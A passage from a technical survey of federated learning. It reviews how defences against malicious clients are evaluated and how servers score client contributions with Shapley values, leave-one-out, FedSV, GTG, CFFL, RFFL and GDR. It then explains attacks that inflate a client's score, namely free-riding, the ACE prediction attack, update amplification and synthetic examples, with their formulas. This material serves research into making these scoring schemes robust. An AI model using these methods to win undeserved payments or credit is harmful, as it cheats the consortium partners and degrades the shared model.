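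FLTrust did much worse in Jia and colleagues' tests than in its designers' own. Cao and colleagues, who designed it, reported a 2 per cent success rate for the scaling attack on CIFAR-10, while Jia and colleagues found 64 per cent. The size of the malicious updates cannot explain the gap, because FLTrust rescales all updates to the same length. Jia and colleagues used a different learning rate and 50 reference examples instead of 100, and either difference may have contributed. On Sentiment140, FLTrust's model was no better than guessing even without an attack. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detection methods often flag honest clients, especially when untargeted and targeted attacks happen together.

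Khan and colleagues looked for such problems systematically by reviewing 50 papers on defences. They identified six common weaknesses in the experiments, then repeated some of the tests without those weaknesses. In the table, the fitted attack is the one Fang and colleagues designed in 2019. The stronger attack is from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also co-wrote *Decoding FL Defenses*.

| Weakness | Share of papers | What happened under better conditions |
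|---|---|---|
| Tests only on MNIST | about 30% | The fitted attack cost the trimmed mean less than 1 point of accuracy on MNIST and up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
| IID data | about 50% | The trimmed mean's accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST fell from 80 to 59 per cent as the data became more uneven |
| Slow training, with one step per client per round | about 40% | On MNIST, the fitted attack cost 15 points with slow training and 2 with FedAvg |
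| No test with very many clients | 76% | With about 300,000 clients, under 2 per cent of them malicious, the fitted attack had no effect on plain averaging |
| Simple attacks, such as label flipping | about 40% | With very uneven data, accuracy was 59 per cent under the fitted attack and 51 under the stronger one |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | In the same model, some clients' accuracy was far below the average |

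Testing on MNIST, with IID data or against weak attacks makes a defence seem stronger than it is. Other weaknesses make attacks look more dangerous than they are. Slow training gives an attacker more rounds in which to do damage, and 20 per cent is an implausible share of malicious clients in a network of phones.

The way researchers simulate uneven data also affects how much damage an attack appears to do. Fang and colleagues put clients into groups whose members hold similar mixes of classes. Khan and colleagues compared this with the Dirichlet method, which draws a separate random mix for each client and produces data closer to real collections such as FEMNIST. At the most uneven settings, the trimmed mean's accuracy under the fitted attack was 75 per cent with the grouped data and 59 per cent with the Dirichlet data. Without an attack, the two differed by only two points.

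Overall accuracy can hide damage too. Khan and colleagues trained a model on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had ten times as many images as any other. Under the fitted attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48 per cent, but its average accuracy across classes was 27 per cent.

The survey re-tested only the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, which tries to repair a model after an attack by estimating the updates that honest clients would have sent. When both methods used the same number of fresh client updates, FedRecover reached about 76 per cent accuracy and retraining from scratch without the malicious clients reached about 80. None of the three re-tested defences uses held-out data or inspects the model's internals. For FLTrust, Zeno, DeepSight and the heat-map detectors, the survey therefore shows which tests to distrust, but not how each defence would perform in better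 tests.

### The signals that defences use

The table lists the signals behind the defences in this section and the previous one. Several defences combine more than one.

| Signal | Defences | What the server treats as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Krum, Bulyan, EnCAgg | An update close to other clients' updates, or to those of known honest clients |
| Length | Norm clipping, FLAME, FLTrust | An update no longer than a limit, the median or the reference |
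| Direction | FLTrust, FLAME | An update that points roughly the same way as the reference or the majority |
| Similarity between clients | FoolsGold | An update that is not too much like another client's |
| History | FLDetector | An update that matches a prediction from the client's own past |
| Loss | Validation checks, Zeno, FLForensics | An update that improves the model on the server's data, or did not push it towards a known mistake |
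| Internals | DeepSight, GradCAM-AE, LayerCAM-AE, SHERPA | A model whose output layer, heat maps or feature use resemble those of other clients' models |

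## How a server scores each client's contribution

The loss checks that some defences use to filter updates can also measure how much each client helped, which matters most when money is at stake. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, give the example of insurance companies that compete for customers but train a risk model together, and so must agree on how to divide its earnings. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, consider fair and reliable scoring essential to the success of collaborations like the MELLODDY project, in which competing drug companies trained drug discovery models together.

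Scores can also determine who takes part, since a server may drop the lowest-scoring clients or give them less weight in the average. Scores help with accountability too, because a low one may point to mislabelled data, an attacker or a free-rider (a client that sends a plausible update without doing the training). *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) uses "free-rider" more broadly, for anyone who benefits from the model while contributing poor or redundant data, and warns that such clients threaten the economics of federated learning.

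The simplest score is a number the client reports itself, such as the size of its dataset, which FedAvg already uses for its weights. But clients have a reason to exaggerate this number once payment depends on it, as Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*. Most scoring rules therefore have the server calculate the score from the updates.

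### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Suppose clients A, B and C train a ten-class classifier. For any group S of these clients, the server can measure v(S), the validation accuracy of a model trained by that group.

| Clients in the group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.60 |
| C alone | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.70 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.85 |

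A and B seem to hold similar data, because either one adds only 0.10 to the other. C is weak alone but holds data the other two lack.

The leave-one-out score is the accuracy the group would lose if one client left:

LOOₖ = v(all clients) − v(all clients except k)

A and B each score 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, and C scores 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, credits a client with the accuracy it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the clients could join:

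φₖ = (1 / N!) Σ [v(Pₖ ∪ {k}) − v(Pₖ)]

N is the number of clients, the sum runs over all N! orders in which they can join, and Pₖ is the set of clients that join before k. With three clients there are six orders.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A, C, B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| B, C, A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
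| C, A, B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C, B, A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.167 |

C ranks first under the leave-one-out rule and last under the Shapley value. If the three clients divided a profit of $1 million in proportion to their scores, C would receive about $429,000 under leave-one-out and $222,000 under Shapley.

Leave-one-out scores are low for A and B because each can stand in for the other. If both left, accuracy would fall to 0.30, but the rule removes only one client at a time. The three scores add up to only 0.35, although the clients together raised accuracy by 0.75. Shapley values always add up to the whole gain. They also give equal credit to clients that contribute equally and none to a client that never adds anything, and if the clients use the model for two purposes, the values for each purpose can be added. The Shapley value is the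 only rule with all these properties, which is why many researchers start from it. A consortium may still prefer the leave-one-out score if it wants to know which single member's departure would lower accuracy most.

### Scoring round by round

Calculating the Shapley value requires the accuracy of every possible group of clients, and N clients form 2ᴺ groups. Ten clients form 1,024 groups, and 20 form more than a million. *Rewarding the Heroes* describes the exact calculation as intractable above about 20 clients. In federated learning, the clients would also have to train a model for each group.

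Wang and colleagues avoid this extra training with the federated Shapley value, or FedSV, which scores each round separately. The server already has the updates from the round, so it can combine any subset of them and test the result:

vₜ(S) = L(wₜ) − L(wₜ + Δ_S)

Here L is the loss on the validation set, wₜ is the global model at the start of the round and Δ_S is the average of the updates from the clients in S. The server computes Shapley values from vₜ for the clients in the round, gives every other client zero, and adds up each client's values over all rounds. The federated leave-one-out score works the same way but compares only the full group with the group minus one client.

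With ten clients per round, the server has to test 1,024 models to calculate the scores exactly. It can instead estimate them by sampling random orders of clients. If v ranges from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues' guarantee that every client's error is within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 48,000 tests for ten clients, far more than the exact calculation. For 20 clients, it requires about 107,000 tests, roughly a tenth as many as the exact calculation.

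Scores from different rounds are hard to compare. The scores in a round add up to that round's improvement, so a round that raises accuracy from 0.10 to 0.60 distributes 100 times as much credit as one that raises it from 0.840 to 0.845. Clients that take part early, when gains tend to be larger, therefore score more. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) warns that FedSV may be unfair. For example, two clients with identical data can get different scores because the server picked one of them more often or earlier. Wang and colleagues tried rescaling the scores in each round to a common size. This made clients with mislabelled data easier to find, but the scores no longer added up to the total gain.

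The experiments also tested whether low scores expose bad clients. The server chose 10 of 100 clients per round, and 20 of the 100 held some wrong labels. FedSV and leave-one-out found these clients about equally well when the data were IID. FedSV did better when the data were not IID, and also at finding clients that planted backdoors. With non-IID data, however, some honest clients scored as low as the attackers, so a server that expelled the lowest scorers would have lost honest clients too.

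### GTG-Shapley and Ripple Shapley

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, reduce the number of models the server has to test. They timed an exact per-round calculation with ten clients on MNIST and found that testing the rebuilt models took 98.5 per cent of the time. Their method, guided truncation gradient Shapley or GTG, saves tests in three ways:

- The server skips a round entirely, and gives every client zero for it, if the round hardly improved the model.
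- Within a sampled order, it stops testing once the remaining gain is below a threshold, and the clients still to come get nothing for that order.
- It rotates the clients through the first few places, so that each one comes early equally often.

The rotation matters because a client's credit depends heavily on when it joins. In the three-client example, A earns 0.50 when it joins first and 0.10 when it joins last. A random sample of orders in which A usually came after B would undervalue A.

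Liu and colleagues compared GTG with exact Shapley values, which they computed by retraining a model for every group of clients. In four of five settings, the ten estimated scores together lay within 0.01 of the exact ones. In the fifth, where clients held different mixes of digits, the error was larger, but GTG was still the most accurate method tested. When the clients' data were alike, GTG was 7.4 times as fast as the next fastest method.

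FedSV and GTG both credit an update only for the improvement in its own round, although the update also changes the starting point for every later round. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Shapley*, add this later effect. Their method scores individual training examples and gives each one a "drop" term for its immediate effect and a "ripple" term for its effect on later rounds. To calculate the ripple, the server multiplies the initial change in the model by a factor for each later round:

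I − ηH

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H describes the curvature of the loss around the current model. For a model with one parameter and ηH = 0.1, each round shrinks what remains of the original change by a tenth, so 35 per cent is left after ten rounds. For large models, Zeng and colleagues keep only the directions in which the loss curves most.

In their 100-round test, training took about twice as long with Ripple Shapley as plain training, and about 100 times as long with FedSV. Much of Ripple Shapley's time saving comes from having clients calculate and upload the drop terms. This is a weakness if clients may cheat, because the server cannot check those numbers.

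### Accuracy and cosine scores

Some rules judge each client's update or model separately and never form groups. CFFL tests each client's model on the server's validation set and gives the client its share of the total accuracy:

CFFLₖ = accₖ / Σⱼ accⱼ

If the three clients' models were as accurate as when each client trains alone, A and B would each get a contribution score of 0.40 and C would get 0.20. Ukaye and colleagues point out that the server may have no validation set, or one that does not resemble the clients' data.

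Cosine scores need no validation data, because they measure how closely a client's update points in the same direction as the combined update. In *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2021), Xu, Lyu and colleagues define the value of a group as the cosine similarity between its combined update and that of all clients, after rescaling each update to the same length. The Shapley value for this measure would again require every group, so they approximate it with a single cosine:

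ψₖ = cos(uₖ, u)

Here uₖ is the client's rescaled update and u is the combined update. The server keeps a running average of ψₖ as the client's score and uses it as the client's weight in the next round. Xu, Jia and colleagues call this method GDR in their work on the ACE attack. High scores can reinforce themselves, since a high-scoring client gains weight, which pulls the combined update towards its own and may raise its score further. RFFL, a closely related method, also scores clients by the cosine between their updates and the combined one.

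GDR rewards clients with models of varying quality, because its designers saw no obvious way to convert updates into money. A client with a low score receives the combined update with most of its smaller entries set to zero. In a test with five clients on MNIST, two had correct labels and the others had 20, 40 and 60 per cent of their labels corrupted. The clean clients scored 0.33 and 0.34 and had 1 to 4 per cent of the entries set to zero. The others scored 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04 and had 35, 68 and 83 per cent set to zero.

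Adaptive weighting, or ADP, averages 1 − cos over the rounds to get a distance dₖ, then converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

ADPₖ = (1 − e^(−1/dₖ)) / (1 + e^(−1/dₖ))

A client with an average distance of 0.5 scores 0.76, and one with a distance of 1 scores 0.46.

All three rules reward agreement with the other clients, so they undervalue clients with rare data. Suppose A and B both send the update (1, 0), and C, the only client that can teach the model a certain class, sends (0, 1). The average is (0.67, 0.33), so by cosine similarity to the average, A and B each score 0.89 and C scores 0.45.

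Ukaye and colleagues designed a rule called CELM for such clients. For every client and class, the server starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it until the client's model responds as strongly as possible for that class. Models trained on many examples of a class tend to respond more strongly. For each class, the server calculates each client's share of the total response, then averages each client's shares across the classes. If there are ten classes and only one client has evidence for one of them, that client gets 0.10 from that class alone, however little data it holds. The method assumes that no client is trying to corrupt the process.

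### Scores that change with the aggregation rule

Researchers usually test scoring rules with FedAvg, but a server may use a different aggregation rule to handle uneven data or attackers. Pejo and colleagues trained a small image model on CIFAR-10 with five clients, repeated each experiment ten times, and compared the GTG and ADP scores under five aggregation rules. These were FedAvg; FedProx, which penalises clients for moving far from the global model; FedNova, which corrects for clients doing different amounts of training; and the robust rules Krum and Zeno. They rescaled the scores to add up to 1, so the average score is 0.20.

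In the most uneven split, one client held 51 per cent of the data and another held 6 per cent. Under FedAvg, ADP gave them scores of 0.556 and 0.054, close to their shares of the data, while GTG gave them 0.187 and 0.198. The largest client would earn about three times as much under ADP as under GTG. Switching to FedProx or FedNova changed the ADP scores by no more than 0.001. Pejo and colleagues count several of these differences as statistically significant, but they are too small to matter for payment.

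Krum had a much larger effect when the clients' labels were noisy. The table shows average scores for clients with anywhere from none to all of their labels replaced at random.

| Score and aggregation rule | No random labels | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, FedAvg | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| ADP, Zeno | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| ADP, Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
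| GTG, FedAvg | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| GTG, Zeno | 0.187 | 0.227 | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
| GTG, Krum | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

ADP ranked the clients sensibly under FedAvg, but under Krum it scored the client with entirely random labels higher than the one with correct labels. Krum adopts a single client's update, so if it picks a noisy one, ADP gives higher scores to clients whose updates resemble it. GTG's scores did not track the label noise under any of the aggregation rules.

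In another test, the data were IID and one of the five clients flipped its labels. ADP gave this attacker the lowest score under FedAvg, Krum and Zeno. GTG gave it 0.192 under FedAvg, 0.198 under Krum and 0.210 under Zeno, the highest score of the five clients. The likely reason is that GTG scores groups using the server's own aggregation rule. If that rule discards the attacker's update, adding the attacker to a group changes nothing, so the attacker loses no credit for the harm its update would have done. But the differences are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.04 between repeated runs, so it is safest to conclude only that GTG could not distinguish this attacker from the honest clients.

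If the clients split $1 million in proportion to their GTG scores, a standard deviation of 0.04 would mean that a client's payment typically varied by about $40,000 between training runs, even if nobody cheated. A client that raised its score by less than 0.04 would be hard to catch from the score alone.

### Averaging over many runs

In *FEDRANDOM*, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) treat the scores from different aggregation rules as noisy measurements of one true contribution and average them. The server picks one of five rules at random in every round. Repeating the whole training run gives a new sequence of rules and another set of scores, so the server can collect as many sets as its computing resources allow. Training once with each rule would give only as many sets as there are rules.

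Geimer and colleagues compared 30 FedRandom runs with one run under each of eight fixed aggregation rules, in 324 settings across four image datasets. They scored clients with a per-round Shapley method. FedRandom's scores varied less between runs in 94 per cent of the settings, and their average was closer to the assumed true contribution in 85 per cent. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the standard deviation fell from 0.050 to 0.007. Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of rules, because FedRandom uses only FedAvg and four close variants, while the eight fixed rules also include Krum.

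The true contribution in these tests was each client's share of the data. If that measure were right, the server could pay by dataset size and would not need Shapley values. Dataset size also does not show whether data is mislabelled. Thirty training runs take a lot of compute, although Geimer and colleagues argue that a few well-equipped organisations can manage them. Averaging the scores removes only chance variation, so a client that inflates its score in every run keeps the whole gain.

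## Raising a score by imitating the global update

Many scoring rules give high credit to a client whose update resembles the combined one. The server sends out the global model in every round, so a client with poor data, or none, can see how the model has been changing and send a similar update.

### Resending the last change

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, considered clients that invent their updates because they have no suitable data or want to save computing time. A client that returns the global model unchanged sends an update of zeros, which a server spots at once. Random numbers are less obvious but teach the model nothing. The delta weights attack instead resends the global model's last change:

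Δ = wₜ − wₜ₋₁

If the server's learning rate is 1, the free-rider is sending back the average of all the updates from the previous round.

Suppose the four honest clients from the earlier five-client example send the same updates, (1.3, ±0.3) and (0.7, ±0.3), in two successive rounds. In the second round, a free-rider sends the average of their first-round updates, (1, 0). The combined update is also (1, 0), so the free-rider's cosine similarity to it is 1, while the honest clients score 0.97 or 0.92. The copy scores higher than the updates it came from because averaging removed the variation specific to each client's data.

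The free-rider also gets a higher Shapley value than each honest client. If a group improves the model by 1 minus the squared distance between its average update and (1, 0), the free-rider's Shapley value is 0.235 and each honest client's is 0.191. The free-rider's is higher because the copy helps most in small groups, where the honest updates have not yet averaged out. The free-rider's leave-one-out score is zero, because the four honest clients reach (1, 0) without it.

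Real updates change from round to round, so a copy is less effective in practice. CFFL and RFFL can give low-scoring clients a worse model, so the accuracy of the free-rider's model measures its reward. The table, from *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022), gives that accuracy in per cent for one free-rider among ten clients. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10 per cent.

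| Dataset | No scoring, delta weights | CFFL, random numbers | CFFL, delta weights | RFFL, random numbers | RFFL, delta weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 98.1 | 10.8 | 77.5 | 10.8 | 87.7 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 95.1 | 25.0 | 40.4 | 10.7 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 86.5 | 10.3 | 56.4 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 84.4 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 9.5 | 17.5 |

Both rules gave the free-rider a worse model than it would have had without scoring. Delta weights still earned much more than random numbers on MNIST, but they earned little under RFFL on CIFAR-10.

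Gao and colleagues found that a free-rider gained little under FedSV. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its share of the credit rose from 0.055 to 0.080, which moved it from tenth place to eighth. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, its share was at most 0.002 with each of the three networks. According to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025), training usually still converges when free-riders take part, but the global model gets worse. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, accuracy fell from 76.8 to 70.6 per cent.

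### Spotting a copied update

Several free-riders using delta weights would all send the same update, which would give them away, so Lin and colleagues also considered free-riders that add random noise to the copy. An average also tends to have a smaller standard deviation across its parameters than a single client's update, and the noise hides this difference.

On MNIST with 100 clients, a general anomaly detector did not detect a single noisy free-rider, but a version that also used the standard deviation ranked it the most suspicious client. With 20 free-riders, no threshold separated them all from the honest clients. Copying was easier to detect when clients joined only some rounds, because the difference between the two models a free-rider had received then covered several rounds and was noticeably large.

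The server also knows the last two global models, so it can work out what a copied update would look like. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026), each client counts how often each weight in the model's second-to-last layer changes by more than the average during local training. The server calculates the counts a delta weights free-rider would have to report and looks for clients with similar counts. It also compares the clients' counts with one another.

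Nakamura tested the method with ten clients, one of which trained honestly for two rounds and then began free-riding with forged counts. The detector's F1 score, which is 1 when it catches every free-rider and raises no false alarms, averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. An earlier detector that only compared clients with one another scored 0 against delta weights on non-IID CIFAR-10. In one run of the weakest setting, an honest client's counts happened to resemble the simulated ones, which caused false alarms. Nakamura did not test ACE, which sends a prediction of the next change instead of a copy of the last one.

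### Predicting the next global update

Xu and colleagues designed ACE for a malicious client that stores the last few global models but never sees the other clients' updates. Let Uₜ = wₜ₊₁ − wₜ be the global update in round t. Before round t is complete, the client predicts it with the formula

Ûₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

FLDetector uses the same formula to predict what a client will send. Here H describes how the global update changes as the model changes. The difference wₜ − wₜ₋₁ is the last global update, so the prediction is delta weights plus a correction.

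Suppose a model has two parameters and the last three global models were (1.00, 0), (1.40, 0.10) and (1.64, 0.20). The first parameter rose by 0.40 and then by 0.24, so its update changed by −0.16 while the parameter moved by 0.40. Dividing the first number by the second gives −0.4 as its entry in H. The second parameter rose by 0.10 both times, so its entry is 0. If the parameters do not affect each other, the client predicts an update of (0.24 − 0.4 × 0.24, 0.10) = (0.144, 0.10). A delta weights client would instead copy the last update, (0.24, 0.10). Even if the true update matches the prediction exactly, the copy's cosine similarity to it is 0.98, so copying is already close when training changes direction slowly.

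The formula comes from the Cauchy mean value theorem, by which the change in gradient between two points equals the average curvature of the loss along the line joining them, multiplied by the displacement. This is exact for the gradient of a fixed loss. But a real global update combines several passes over each client's data in small random batches, so the prediction would contain some error even if the client knew the curvature perfectly.

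For a model with a million parameters, the matrix H would have a trillion entries. The client therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the product of H and a vector without constructing H. It needs only the recent changes in the global model and in the global update. With three stored changes, this takes about 19 operations per parameter.

If the server scores clients on validation data, the malicious client can repeat the calculation and send the change predicted for two rounds instead of one. Honest clients make several passes over their data in a round, so a one-round prediction may look undertrained by comparison. Under CFFL, however, predicting additional rounds lowered the malicious client's score.

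### Falling back when the correction is large

The client cannot check a prediction before sending it, and errors build up over successive rounds. ACE treats a large correction as a warning. The client uses the prediction only if

‖H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)‖ ≤ ℓ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖

where ℓ is a tolerance that Xu and colleagues set to 1. The correction may then be no longer than the last global update. In the example, the correction is (−0.096, 0), with length 0.096, and the last update has length 0.26, so the client sends its prediction. Otherwise it trains on its own data or resends the last global update with a little noise, as it also does in the first few rounds, when it has too few past models. In the main experiments it resent the last update.

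Xu and colleagues tested ACE with and without this check on CIFAR-10. When they used CFFL and gave clients very different amounts of data, the attack failed without the check. The malicious client stayed in last place with a share of 0.053, and the global model's accuracy fell from 62.0 to 56.9 per cent. With the check, the client's share was 0.106. The check made no difference under RFFL.

### Why a longer update raises a cosine score

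If the server uses cosine similarity, the malicious client can raise its score further by multiplying its prediction by a factor c greater than 1. Its own update is part of the combined update that the server compares it with. Let u be the client's update, α its weight in the average and U the combined update. Sending cu instead of u changes the combined update to

U′ = U + (c − 1)αu

The added term points along u, so it turns the combined update towards the malicious client's update. By the paper's Proposition 1, cos(U′, u) is at least as large as cos(U, u).

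Proposition 2 gives the factor needed to overtake a particular rival. If the rival sends v and currently scores higher, the malicious client catches up when

c ≥ 1 + ‖U‖ [cos(U, v) − cos(U, u)] / (α‖u‖ [1 − cos(u, v)])

Suppose three clients have equal weights. Two honest ones send (1, 0) and the malicious one sends (0.6, 0.8). The combined update is (0.87, 0.27), so each honest client scores 0.96 and the malicious one 0.81. The formula gives c = 2. If the malicious client multiplies its update by 2 and sends (1.2, 1.6), all three score 0.89. With c = 4, the malicious client scores 0.96 and the honest ones score 0.81.

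The malicious client in this example raises its score by pulling the model in its own direction, which could damage the model if that direction were bad. ACE avoids this as long as it predicts the global update well. Proposition 2 assumes that the server averages updates with fixed weights, so it does not cover a server that clips long updates. Amplification should also have little effect under GDR, which rescales every update to the same length before comparing directions.

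In the experiments, amplification added little to the gain from prediction alone. Under RFFL on CIFAR-10, with very uneven amounts of data, the malicious client's share was 0.045 when it trained honestly, 0.196 with an unamplified prediction and 0.212 with c = 2.5. All the results below are for c = 1.

### How much the scores rose

Xu and colleagues simulated ten clients over 60 rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They tested five scoring rules: FedSV, leave-one-out, CFFL, GDR and RFFL. The one malicious client was always the client that scored lowest when all ten trained honestly.

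They divided the data in three ways. In the first, every client got a random sample of equal size. In the second, the amount of data per client followed a power law, so that on CIFAR-10 the smallest client had 731 images and the largest 7,265. In the third, clients had different numbers of classes, and the client with the fewest had 6 of the 10 classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 of the 200 on Tiny-ImageNet.

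The table shows the malicious client's share of the total score on CIFAR-10, first with honest training and then with ACE. An equal share would be 0.1. The client's rank with ACE is in brackets; with honest training it always ranked last. A negative share means the client counted as harmful under the scoring rule.

| Rule | Equal random samples | Uneven amounts | Missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
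| FedSV | 0.092 → 0.151 (1st) | −0.024 → 0.137 (2nd) | −0.392 → 0.119 (5th) |
| CFFL | 0.099 → 0.105 (1st) | 0.086 → 0.106 (2nd) | 0.079 → 0.115 (2nd) |
| RFFL | 0.096 → 0.192 (1st) | 0.045 → 0.196 (1st) | 0.096 → 0.189 (1st) |

The malicious client's rank can overstate how much the attack earns. If the clients divided $1 million according to their scores, the malicious client under CFFL with equal samples would move from last place to first but gain only about $6,000, because ten models of similar accuracy get nearly the same CFFL score. Under RFFL with uneven amounts of data, its payment would rise from $45,000 to $196,000. A high score also raises the client's weight in later rounds, as it does under GDR.

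On Tiny-ImageNet with missing classes, ACE moved the weakest client from last place to second under CFFL, with a share of 0.108. Delta weights, data augmentation and doubling the length of an honest update left it last. These simpler methods did better elsewhere, and under RFFL with missing classes some gained as many places as ACE, though with lower scores.

The two propositions about ACE concern a score based on cosine distance, and Pejo and colleagues describe ACE as an attack on that rudimentary score. But the experiments also include FedSV and leave-one-out, which measure the effect on validation loss. On CIFAR-10 with equal samples, the malicious client's leave-one-out share rose from 0.051 to 0.231.

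ACE also worked with more clients and with less information. In tests with 10, 20 and 50 clients under CFFL and RFFL, the malicious client ranked first in 14 of 18 settings. With 50 clients and uneven amounts of data, its RFFL share rose from 0.007 to 0.064. The attack still raised the client's score when the client guessed the wrong scoring rule. The gain was smaller when the server picked only half the clients in each round, because the predictions were less precise. In that case, the client's share under FedSV with equal samples rose from 0.083 to 0.116.

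### Accuracy and computing time

The table shows the final accuracy of the global model, in per cent, without and with ACE.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, equal samples | CIFAR-10, missing classes | Tiny-ImageNet, missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV | 71.2 → 71.3 | 56.3 → 57.6 | 45.0 → 45.9 |
| CFFL | 71.8 → 70.4 | 50.0 → 52.5 | 40.0 → 42.0 |
| GDR | 71.0 → 70.3 | 56.7 → 59.2 | 44.8 → 46.6 |
| RFFL | 71.8 → 70.7 | 57.7 → 57.4 | 46.7 → 46.5 |

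Accuracy rose in 27 of the 45 combinations of rule, dataset and data split, and the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 3.75. Most of the larger gains came when clients' data lacked some classes. The weakest client's own data were poor, so replacing its update with a prediction built from all clients' earlier updates often helped.

The model keeps improving because the other nine clients still train. A predicted update contains only what the global model already reflects, so a consortium in which most members used ACE would learn very little. Nakamura similarly points out that free-riders would defeat their own purpose if they were the majority.

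ACE also saves computing time. For the CIFAR-10 network, a prediction took 0.004 seconds per round on a high-end graphics processor, while honest training took 1.10 seconds. Over 60 rounds, ACE would take about a quarter of a second and honest training 66 seconds. Across the datasets and scoring rules, ACE was between 7 and 271 times as fast as honest training. Saving a minute of computing is worth very little to a bank or hospital, so the main benefit would be earning a high score without good data.

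### Where imitation falls short

When all clients held equal random samples, data augmentation sometimes raised the score slightly more than ACE did. In data augmentation, a client adds rotated, rescaled and cropped copies of its own pictures to its dataset and then trains normally. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra pictures gave the client an advantage by making its data different from everyone else's.

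Honest clients also commonly augment their data, and some of the extra credit may be deserved. Under CFFL on CIFAR-10 with equal samples, the global model reached 73.1 per cent accuracy when the client augmented its data, 71.8 when it trained normally and 70.4 when it used ACE. The gap between augmentation and ACE contradicts Xu and colleagues' statement that accuracy under ACE is always within 1 per cent of the best result.

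Gao and colleagues tested imitation under FedSV with a client that only matched its update's direction and length to those of an honest reference. The client rose from last of ten to seventh, with a share of 0.105. When it used their full attack, which also trains on synthetic examples of classes the client lacks, it reached fourth, with a share of 0.163.

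## Raising a score with synthetic data or false reports, and lowering a rival's

A client that imitates the global update only repeats progress the other clients have already made. Rules such as FedSV and leave-one-out give more credit for knowledge the other clients lack, so a client with poor data can score higher by appearing to hold examples that the others don't. It can also calculate which update would score highest, or misreport its training while the server computes the scores.

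### Synthetic examples of missing classes

Suppose three clients train a ten-class classifier, and a group's accuracy is the share of classes for which at least one member has examples. A has examples of classes 0 to 4, B of classes 3 to 9, and C of only classes 0 to 2. The Shapley value splits the credit for each class equally among the clients that have examples of it, so A gets 0.25, B gets 0.60 and C gets 0.15. If C adds convincing synthetic examples of classes 5 to 9, its score rises to 0.40 and B's falls to 0.35. The shared model's accuracy does not change, because the group already had examples of all ten classes.

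Gao and colleagues based an attack called latent optimisation on this idea. The malicious client needs a decoder, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into images. Gao and colleagues give the client a decoder pre-trained on the same kind of images as the task uses. The client changes the images by changing z.

In each round, the client decodes z into a small batch of images and labels them with classes that are rare or missing in its own data. It adjusts z over several steps, decodes it again, and trains on the new images and its real ones. If the resulting update is too long or too far from honest clients' updates, the client corrects it. It starts the next round from the same z, so the images change along with the global model.

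The client adjusts z to reduce a sum of three terms:

L(z) = [1 − cos(s, g)] + | ‖s‖ − ‖g‖ | + CE

Here s is the direction and strength with which training on the synthetic batch would push the model, and g is a reference update that resembles an honest one. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which equals −ln p when the global model gives the chosen label probability p. The first term favours images that push the model in the same direction as the reference, the second favours a push of the same strength, and the third favours images that the model recognises as their labelled class.

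Suppose g is (0.3, 0.4), s is (0.6, 0) and the model gives the chosen labels a probability of 0.5. The cosine is 0.6, so the first term is 0.40. The lengths are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second term is 0.10. The third is 0.69, and the total is 1.19. The last two terms partly conflict, because an image that the model already classifies perfectly barely changes the model in training. Gao and colleagues weighted the terms equally and did not test other weights.

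The published formula compares g with the gradient of the loss, which points in the opposite direction to a training step. Used as published, it would steer the client against the other clients' progress, so the version above reverses the sign.

The real images still dominate the client's update. Gao and colleagues describe the update as (1 − α)gᵣ + αgₛ, where gᵣ comes from the real data, gₛ from the synthetic data, and α is small. If gᵣ is (0.5, 0), gₛ is (0, 0.5) and α is 0.1, the client sends (0.45, 0.05), only about six degrees from its honest update.

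The algorithm takes g from the honest updates, although the attacker supposedly cannot see them. An ordinary client could instead use the last global change as g, but that single vector would not show how much the honest updates vary, so the client would have to guess how far it could safely deviate.

### Scores and accuracy in nine settings

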